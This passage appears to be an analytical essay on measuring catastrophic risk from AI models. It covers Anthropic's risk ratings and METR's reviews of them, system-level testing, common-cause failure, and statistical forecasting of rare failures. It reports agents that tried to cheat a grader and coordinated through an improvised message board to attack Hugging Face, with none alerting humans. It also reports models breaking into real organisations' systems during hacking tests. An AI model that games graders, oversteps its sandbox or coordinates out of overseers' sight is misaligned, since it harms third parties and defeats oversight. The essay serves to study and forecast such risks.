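Anthropic states the claims mostly as verbal probabilities, so it is hard to check how the company combined them. Claim 3 is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Of the four supporting arguments, experience with earlier models and Anthropic's alignment tests each make such misalignment "unlikely". The training of the current models and experiments with training designed to cause misalignment each make it "somewhat unlikely".

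Suppose "unlikely" means 20% and "somewhat unlikely" means 40%, and each argument starts from even odds. If the arguments are independent, we can multiply the odds:

1/4 × 1/4 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 1/36

This gives a probability of 2.7%, which most people would call very unlikely. But the arguments could share a weakness. If Anthropic's tests cannot detect a certain kind of misalignment, they would have missed it in earlier models as well as current ones. If all four arguments depended on the same faulty evidence, combining them would leave the probability near 20%.

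On 14 August 2026 Anthropic raised its overall rating for this risk from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The new rating could therefore reflect more dangerous models, weaker evidence of safety or a more cautious assessor, so a rise of one level is poor evidence that failures will become more common.

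A label can also stay the same while the case for it weakens. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the personal blog ai.rud.is, observes that Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "low" with noticeably less conviction, because the models had outgrown its best task-based tests. A "low" rating based on a test that no longer distinguishes between models deserves less trust than one based on a demanding test.

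### METR's reviews of Anthropic's ratings

Outside reviewers can check whether the evidence supports a rating, as METR has done for Anthropic several times. In March 2026, METR published two versions of its review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one for Anthropic's February text and one for a revised text that METR received on 3 March. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. The risk itself could still have been very low.

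In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the rating that Anthropic had raised in August. According to Mowshowitz's summary on thezvi, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

That agreement offers limited reassurance because Jurkovic and colleagues based their review, which they call relatively lightweight, solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could not have found problems that Anthropic had missed or left out. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR says its conclusions did not change during the company's review.

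METR had far more access for its next assessment. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from models up to 15 July was low. The two disagreed about Anthropic's early warning threshold, which METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed.

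Readers could not easily settle that disagreement. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complained that the report "is missing too much". The article also notes that METR depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access, which some critics think limits its ability to act as a check.

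Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied to the November assessment in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This may be a good reason to withhold the evidence from competitors, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement and does not rule out showing the evidence to more independent reviewers.

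### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is that AI must double the speed of the company's progress, which should be easier to check than "low" because it includes a number. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. Both figures could be right, since faster individual work need not speed up the whole company equally, but a panel relying on staff impressions would reach a very different rating from one relying on benchmarks.

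A few days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 with its own estimate of 1.88 and an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. It had refitted the trend 100 times, and 32 of the results were 2 or higher. Anthropic still said it believed use of the model did not double its rate of progress. Mowshowitz argues that nobody could say this confidently from these figures. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who also thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

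Anthropic has a partial defence, because the estimates measure how fast scores are rising, whatever the cause, and METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, not necessarily all of it. If AI caused 60% of the extra speed, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.5. But nobody has measured AI's share precisely, and benchmark scores are only a proxy for research progress.

The policy's wording mattered as much as the measurement, because the threshold applies when Anthropic observes "or expects" the acceleration. The day after it released Mythos 5.2, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic updated its stock market filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Within two days, the company had said both that its current model did not reach a factor of two and that the company as a whole had met the threshold. The statements are compatible, but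 someone who read only one of them would get the wrong impression.

### What would show a rating wrong

Nobody can calculate whether Anthropic's "low" ratings for catastrophic risks are well calibrated, because there is only one rating per risk every few months and almost no outcomes to compare them with. If no catastrophe follows a "low" rating, the rating could be right, or the company could have been lucky. A catastrophe would not prove the rating wrong either, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

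Testing the assumptions behind a rating is more practical than waiting for an attack to show that the rating was wrong. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. But until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations with its models, which came to 133 million chats, according to The Next Web. This gap meant that Anthropic's earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons relied on a false assumption, and Anthropic retroactively raised the rating when it disclosed the gap, according to ai.rud.is.

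Developers could make more of their assumptions testable by saying in advance which results would change their minds, but they often don't. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that several biology tests suggested its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, but it did not explain how it knew they hadn't yet reached that point. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about Anthropic's reports and says the company's assessments of each new model ultimately come down to "vibes", although he thinks most of the resulting decisions are good.

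The omission is more serious when a company updates an old argument for each new model. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said that growing abilities had weakened some claims behind its misalignment rating, but that the conclusion still held because the remaining evidence was more than sufficient. Mowshowitz accepts this for now but worries that a company could dismiss each small change in turn. If every release removes a little support and no one has said how much the rating needs, the label could stay at "low" long after the original argument has stopped supporting it.

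Developers can also change the thresholds. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that Anthropic can change its policy at any time, and the August Risk Report lists revised thresholds for automated research and new weapons. A revision can have good reasons, such as a test that has become too easy, but ratings from before and after it are comparable only if the developer applies the old and new thresholds to the same model.

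For CB-2, Anthropic could announce before the next exercise that the threshold would be met if two teams scored at least 6 out of 10 for feasibility, and explain why it chose 6. Experts could then object to the number before the company had a finished model waiting for release.

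## Why scores for the parts do not give the risk of the whole

Thresholds such as CB-2 apply to models, but the pharmacy's customers use a system that combines a model with instructions, a drug database, a memory of earlier conversations and a filter. Each of these can raise or lower the failure rate. The pharmacy could have a good score for every part and still not know how often its chatbot will harm somebody.

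The same model can behave very differently in two systems. After its agents broke into another company's computers in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computers outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate with the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products could be less than 1% of the rate with the lighter versions it uses for research. Using the research rate to predict the product's behaviour could therefore overestimate the risk a hundredfold, and using the product rate to judge the safety of research could underestimate it by as much. The exact ratio deserves some caution because OpenAI was testing its own product after an embarrassing incident.

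Companies have recognised the problem in principle. *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends testing systems as well as models because added safeguards change behaviour.

### Harm when every part works

A system can cause harm even if none of its parts fails. Suppose a customer asks the chatbot how much of a painkiller she can take, and it answers up to 4 grams of paracetamol a day. An hour later she asks about a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol, and it gives the same limit. The model answered both questions correctly, the database was up to date, and the filter passed each answer because neither exceeded the daily maximum. But if she follows both answers, she could take 8 grams in a day, twice the maximum.

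Memory would help if the model used it to connect the second question with the first. But the chatbot may also store a wrong dose and repeat it at every later visit. Users also change the failure rate. A customer who rewords her question after each block gives the filter several chances to miss a wrong answer, much as a persistent attacker does.

Fault trees are poor at finding such problems because they start from parts that fail. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method associated with the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from control. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, and what information each controller receives. For each action a controller can take, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller:

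- doesn't take the action
- takes it when it shouldn't
- takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order
- stops it too soon or continues it for too long.

They then look for reasons why a controller might do this. Often it has a wrong picture of the process it controls. In the paracetamol example, the filter had passed every test of its accuracy, but it lets the second answer through when it shouldn't because it has no information about the first. The pharmacy could fix this by giving the filter the customer's whole history.

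STPA produces a list of dangerous interactions, not a failure rate, so it is most useful for finding new kinds of failure. It depends on analysts thinking of the relevant controllers and the mistakes those controllers could make.

In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026, its models broke into the systems of three real organisations during hacking tests, partly because they had an inaccurate picture of their surroundings. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside evaluator's test environment had left the internet open. In one case, the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

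Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have explained away signs that the targets were real, and that they were too willing to do harm to achieve a narrow goal. A hacking score from such a test would describe what a model does to a practice target, but not the chance that the target is real, which depends on the people and software around the model.

### Common-cause failure

Anthropic also acknowledged that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Adding more layers can help, but it is easy to overestimate how much.

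Suppose the pharmacy's filter misses 1% of dangerous answers, and a second model that checks the answers also misses 1%. If their failures are independent, 1 in 10,000 dangerous answers gets past both. But the two safeguards could share a weakness, such as poor Portuguese or reliance on the same out-of-date entry in the drug database.

Engineers allow for this with a common-cause factor, β, which is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause that defeats both. If each safeguard misses a share p of dangerous answers, then

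joint miss rate = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers cases where both safeguards fail for separate reasons. With p = 1% and β = 0.1, the joint miss rate is 0.1% + 0.0081%, or about 0.11%. Although only a tenth of the failures have a shared cause, the two safeguards together miss about 11 times as many dangerous answers as they would if they were independent.

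A third safeguard with the same weakness would barely help. Multiplying the three scores gives a joint miss rate of one in a million, but the shared cause would keep the actual rate at about one in 1,000. The pharmacy would do better to find out what the safeguards have in common and replace one of them with something different, such as a pharmacist.

Nobody can calculate β from separate scores, so the pharmacy has to run both safeguards on the same dangerous answers and count how many get past both. In a test with 10,000 dangerous answers, it should expect about one to get past both if the failures are independent, and 11 if β is 0.1. With 1,000 answers, it should expect 0.1 and 1.1, which are too close to tell apart. Attackers look for inputs that defeat every safeguard at once, so a β measured on ordinary conversations will probably be too low for deliberate attacks.

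### End-to-end tests

The most direct way to measure a system's failure rate is to test it whole. Singapore's AI Safety Institute explains how in *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026). Testers should access the system as its users do, with the same tools, services and filters. They should reproduce its memory, including past interactions that might affect its answers, and any simulated tools should respond as the real ones would. The pharmacy would need test customers with histories, including some who take several medicines.

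Singapore AISI recommends measuring both the outcome and the path to it. For a pharmacy chatbot, the outcome might be whether the customer received the right dose, and the path whether the chatbot looked it up or guessed. A chatbot that guesses well would score highly on outcomes until the pharmacy stocked a drug unfamiliar to the chatbot. Testers should also check whether an agent did what it claims to have done. A flexible agent may reach the right result by a route testers did not expect, so they have to be careful with path measures.

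Component scores are better suited to finding out why a complete system does badly than to predicting its overall risk. For example, a system might leak private data when the model calls a tool or when it writes its answer, and the two leaks need different repairs.

An end-to-end test result applies to one configuration, and a pharmacy that changes each of five parts once a month, at different times, will have about 60 configurations in a year. Results from different deployments are also hard to compare, which Singapore AISI lists as an open problem. Its guidance is sensible but includes no evidence of how well end-to-end tests predict failures after release.

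Testers also have to make the test environment closely resemble the real one while preventing the system from affecting anything outside it, and these aims can conflict. Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and that the model took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

### How groups differ from single agents

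Even a complete agent may behave differently when it interacts with other agents. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, published in 2025, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied groups of 24 to 200 language-model agents. In each round, two agents each picked a name from a list and earned a reward if their choices matched. An agent could see only its own recent rounds and was not told that it belonged to a group. The groups settled on shared names without central direction. They could also develop a strong preference for one name even when individual agents showed none, so a bias test on a single agent could miss a bias in the group.

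Groups can also be more or less capable than their members. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team on the same tasks. On financial analysis, which agents can divide between them, a team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent. On tasks where each step depends on the previous one, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. These experiments measured coordination and performance, not harm, but they show that a single agent's score can overestimate or underestimate how well a team will perform.

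The reproduction number, R, from epidemiology could be used to measure how a behaviour spreads among agents. R would be the average number of other agents that pick up the behaviour from each agent that has it. If R stays below 1, one original case leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) cases in total, which is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the behaviour can spread through most of the group.

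Suppose the pharmacy uses several agents that share notes, and one of them records the wrong maximum dose for a drug. Testing each agent alone would show how often it writes a wrong note, but the harm also depends on how many other agents copy that note. The pharmacy could estimate R by planting a harmless false note in a test copy of the system and counting the agents that repeat it.

### The Hugging Face attack

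In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capability. The agents were supposed to work alone, but all had access to a shared service for installing software, and some used it as a message board.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

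The attack grew out of attempts to cheat. Agents had worked out the answers that ExploitGym asks for, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to check how they had obtained them. Most seem to have attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the grader. OpenAI's version did not make that check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. This was another mistake about the environment, and no score for hacking ability would have revealed it.

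METR counted 53 agents that had posted on the message board within three hours of the first message and 76 within six. The second three hours added 23 agents, 43% as many as the first three. If the number of new agents had kept falling at that rate every three hours, the board would have levelled off at about 94 agents. It reached 1,200 because OpenAI launched further batches of agents over the next few days. An early estimate of spread would have been badly wrong unless the forecaster also knew how many agents were about to arrive.

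On 11 July, participation in the attack rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90%, after one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. It is hard to say how much of the increase was due to the influence of other agents, because the discovery also made the attack more practical. A controlled experiment could have separated the two effects by telling some agents about the discovery without showing them their peers' messages.

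Individual transcripts show agents influencing each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent ran the code. Some agents refused to take part, but they did not warn anyone. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found three to six in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one tried to.

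METR also judged that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a long time. In the clearest example, some agents arranged for information about the grading process to reach the board after they had submitted their work. A lone agent could not have used this information, because it stops running when it submits. But METR did not test lone agents for comparison, and the group never found a general way to fool the grader during the period METR studied.

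These findings have other limitations. OpenAI chose the period that METR investigated, and that period excluded most of the earlier incidents in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. The agents made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. The large differences, such as 20% versus 90%, are probably more reliable than the finer details.

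### What could have forecast the attack

A capability score could have shown that the attack was possible, but not that it would happen. ExploitGym was itself a capability test, and it treated every agent as a separate attempt, so it could not measure what hundreds of agents could do by sharing their work.

The scale would have been a problem for ordinary propensity tests. Suppose one agent in 10,000 starts a message board when it gets stuck. A test of 1,000 separate agents has only about a 10% chance of including such an agent, but a run of 30,000 has a 95% chance. If the others join in, one such agent is enough to change what the group does, and the average agent's behaviour would then be a very poor guide to the group's.

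A developer tracking only how often agents communicated with each other without authorisation would also have seen no warning. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that the overall rate of this communication had stayed roughly constant, while serious cases, such as sharing data, had risen sharply. Attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment also became more common during training. Either increase could have supported a forecast that the problem was getting worse, but OpenAI measured them after the attack, when it knew what to look for.

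The most useful number available beforehand was probably the count of tasks that no model had ever solved. These were 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents could become more likely to use the board when it allowed them more reasoning. Together, the two measures could have helped OpenAI predict which agents were most likely to break the rules, but not that 700 agents would attack the same company.

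Anthropic has some evidence that training on flawed tasks can make a model more dangerous. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face attack, this model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. The version from before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less. Such simulations might therefore help rank models by this kind of risk, but Anthropic could build these only because the attack had already happened.

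No established metric predicted the target, the number of agents or how they organised themselves. The attack surprised even a specialist, as one of the investigators explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. But OpenAI did have warning of the underlying behaviour. An internal team had seen an agent using an improvised message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security alert led staff to another board on 27 June, but they decided that the test did not need to stop.

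OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack. A fairer test would use incidents that the developers had not studied and count false alarms as well as successes.

A closely watched trial run might have revealed the risk without any new metric. OpenAI erased the earlier message board on 6 July when it replaced the shared service, and let the tests restart the next day. Agents were communicating again within about 20 hours of the first runs that METR examined. They first extracted files from Hugging Face's servers another two and a half days later, which would have given someone reading the messages enough time to stop the run.

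## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

A trial run reveals only the failures that happen during it. OpenAI's agents began misbehaving within a day, but a failure that occurs once in a million uses will almost certainly not appear in a test of a few thousand uses. Developers have to estimate the probability of such rare failures some other way.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the pharmacy runs 3,000 independent test conversations and finds no failures. The failure rate could still be above zero, so the pharmacy needs to know how high it could be before a clean result became implausible. If the rate is p, the chance of n clean conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

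p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is close to 3/n. For 3,000 conversations the bound is about 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 failures in a million uses.

Ruling out common failures takes few test runs. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing agents trained by reinforcement learning, about 45 runs without a failure can show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. Even that rate may be too high for a popular product, because if the average chance of failure is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 63%.

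The bound applies only to uses like those in the test. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that a reliability assessment must specify the intended use and what counts as a failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no harmful answers should change our estimate of a model's failure rate. Such a test is good evidence about common failures but very weak evidence about rare ones. Suppose we think a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%. If it answers 520 prompts without a harmful answer, the odds become about 14 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. If the two candidate rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result moves the odds only to 1.3 to 1. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000 and the lower is half that, even 100,000 prompts without a harmful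 answer would not move the odds to 2 to 1.

### The chance of an unfamiliar failure

Most tests find a few kinds of failure, which the developer then fixes, but there may be other kinds that nobody has seen. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to estimate the total probability of such unseen kinds, for problems such as the chance that the next animal a naturalist meets is a new species. His method, called the Good–Turing estimate, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If the pharmacy finds 12 kinds of failure in 10,000 conversations, four of them only once, the next conversation has about a 4 in 10,000 chance of containing a new kind.

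The pharmacy might recalculate this figure every evening and stop testing on the first day it looks low enough. An ordinary 95% bound would then be wrong more than 5% of the time, because each check is another opportunity to stop on a bound that is too low by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound that stays valid whenever the tester stops. On records of real coding agents, it was also tighter than a Good–Turing bound designed for a single check.

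The basic method assumes that the test conversations come from the same distribution as the real ones, though an extension allows for known differences. The method is one of the few that address new kinds of failure directly. However, it bounds only how often they will occur and doesn't measure their harm, so the unseen 4 in 10,000 could be spelling mistakes or fatal overdoses.

### Near misses and elicitation probability

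A pass-or-fail test doesn't show how close each passed query came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a single sampled response to a given query shows a given behaviour. If a question about mixing two sleeping pills gets a dangerous answer once in 1,000 samples, its elicitation probability is 0.1%, and a test that samples one answer would almost certainly record a pass.

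*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual test, with one answer per request, can miss harmful behaviour that appears under repeated sampling. The study put 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 random samples per request, it had answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6% rate on the single-answer test but reached only 63.9% under repeated sampling. Some of the increase could be grader error, since a grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would produce at least one false alarm on 63% of requests.

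### Extending the line

Jones and colleagues use elicitation probabilities to forecast what will happen with far more queries than they test. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. The score rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival probability S of each, which is the share of all queries that would score higher. For the top score among 1,000 queries, S is about 1 in 1,000; for the second, it is about 2 in 1,000.
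4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through those ten points and extend it to rarer queries.

Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. Its survival probability is 1/n, so

log(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

Since log(1/n) is −log n, rearranging gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

The equation printed in the paper gives b the opposite sign. This looks like a mistake, because the paper's appendix implies the version above. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) also uses that version. The probability for a given score Q is p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

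For example, using two points instead of ten, suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 of the pharmacy's queries have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least 1%. The scores are −1.93 and −1.53, so a is about −5.68 and b about −15.58. The line then gives a probability of at least 4.6% for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 queries and 12.9% for the riskiest 1 in 100,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log p by 1.5, from 6.9 to 4.6, 3.1 and 2.0. With the sign as printed, the estimate for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 would be 99%.

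The straight line is hard to justify. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that the highest values from many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, for which the line is straight in the tail. They support this assumption by analogy with the regular way that language models improve with more training, not by proof, so the case for the method depends on how well it predicts.

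### Three measures of risk at scale

The line can produce three different forecasts:

- Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries. In the example, the forecast for 100,000 queries is 12.9%.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 4.6%, it is 1 in 10,000.
- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each of the n queries once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

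The worst query is the one most likely to cause a failure, not the most harmful one. An attacker who finds it can keep repeating it. Aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to cause a failure. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 86%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast whether models would reveal information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. The researchers divided these queries into small test sets and larger simulated deployments, then compared forecasts from the test sets with the results in the deployments. Their own method fitted a line to the top ten test results, while the baseline fitted a log-normal curve to all of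 them.

The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. Underestimates matter because they give developers false confidence.

The table gives the mean error on a logarithmic scale, where 1 means wrong by a factor of 10 and 2 by a factor of 100.

| Forecast | Straight line | Log-normal |
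|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, one harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, one harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, one harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

A mean error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, yet 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Forecasts were more accurate with larger test sets. With 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment, 86% were within a factor of ten.

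The last two rows come from multiple-choice questions in which one option was misaligned, such as resisting a shutdown. The researchers used about 100,000 versions of the model's instructions and forecast the probability the model would give that option under the worst version. The errors are very small, probably in part because the probabilities were already high. When no test version had pushed the misaligned option above 50%, the mean error rose to 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. The two methods did about equally well on averages over several questions.

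Measuring the probability of one exact sentence takes little compute, because it can be calculated from the model's word probabilities without sampling. But that probability excludes every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku 100 to 500 times per query and checked whether the key term appeared anywhere in the answer. Forecasts of worst-query risk had a mean error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test gave a mean error of 0.47, or a factor of three. When the highest probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

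The forecasts were less useful for choosing between an expensive model and a cheap one that could write more queries for the same money. They correctly picked the model that would find the most effective harmful query 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. Their accuracy rose to 79% when the two models' true results differed by a factor of more than 100.

All of this evidence comes from models released in 2024, and Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same distribution. The simulated attackers also did not change their approach after refusals. The experiments therefore show that the line can often predict failures at 10 to 1,000 times the scale of the test, when only scale changes. A real product may receive billions of queries, and its users may start asking about topics that did not come up in the test.

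### When the test misses a rare kind of query

Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on user-written prompts from the toxic part of WildChat, a public collection. They forecast the highest probability, among the prompts in a deployment, that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast made from 250 prompts for a deployment of 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

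They trace such errors to three causes. The first is noise in the top scores, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high when the line uses ten of them. The second is that a real tail may curve away from the line in either direction. The third is that the test may miss a rare, dangerous kind of query, which makes the forecast too low.

Suppose one pharmacy conversation in 10,000 involves a patient with kidney failure, and the chatbot gives half of these patients a dangerous dose. A test of 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of including such a patient, while a deployment of 100,000 should include about ten. If the test includes none, extrapolating the line might give a worst-query risk of 12.9% when the true figure is 50%. A better method of fitting the line would not help, because the other conversations contain no information about patients with kidney failure.

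Forecasts are less accurate when the test prompts differ from those in deployment. In a game where users try to extract a password from a model, Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest kind of attack and the deployment prompts from the others, which more than quadrupled the forecast's average squared error. They also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by common statistical measures and still differ enormously in their extremes.

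Their solution is to fine-tune the model so that its behaviour in a small test better predicts its behaviour in a large deployment, using repeated splits of a large set of queries to simulate both. In the password game this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a version that barely changed the model cut it by a factor of 3.2. These results are promising, but the fine-tuned models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the training only covers kinds of query the developer can already sample. The researchers also warn that a model could learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

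### Importance sampling

Forecasts extend a trend from failures that are fairly rare to failures that are very rare. Importance sampling measures the rare ones directly, by making them common and then correcting for having done so. Researchers create an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, sample answers from it, and weight each answer by its relative probability under the original:

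estimate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of samples, h(xᵢ) is 1 if answer xᵢ is harmful and 0 if not, and p(xᵢ) and q(xᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and altered models give that answer. Suppose the original gives one particular dangerous answer once in 100,000 samples and the altered model gives it once in 10. A thousand samples from the altered model will contain about 100 dangerous answers, each with a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate is 1 in 100,000. A thousand samples from the original would have a 1% chance of containing any.

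The method can give a wrong estimate when the altered model fails differently from the original. Suppose the original also gives a second dangerous answer nine times in 100,000, but the altered model gives it only once in 100,000. The thousand samples will almost certainly miss it, and the estimate will be a tenth of the true rate. The researchers could not detect this error from the sample.

Angell and colleagues built their altered models by adding a vector to the network's internal activity that makes the model less likely to refuse. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling to get matching estimates. With 500 samples they could estimate failure probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 plain samples would have only a 5% chance of including any failure that rare. They could check their results only against 10,000 plain samples, so their estimates for much rarer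 failures are largely unverified.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied much rarer events in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They trained the altered model to produce the rare event, and tested more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in the group that was easiest to check, importance sampling was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. On the smaller of their two models, an average of 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. They also tested a method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) that searches by making small changes to existing answers. It found none of the events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

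However, those models were tiny by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and the events in that group concerned which words appeared in the output, not harm. Yang and colleagues also held the prompt fixed, so their method estimates how often one prompt leads to failure. Estimating the failure rate in deployment would require knowing which prompts users will send.

### Other ways to sample the tail

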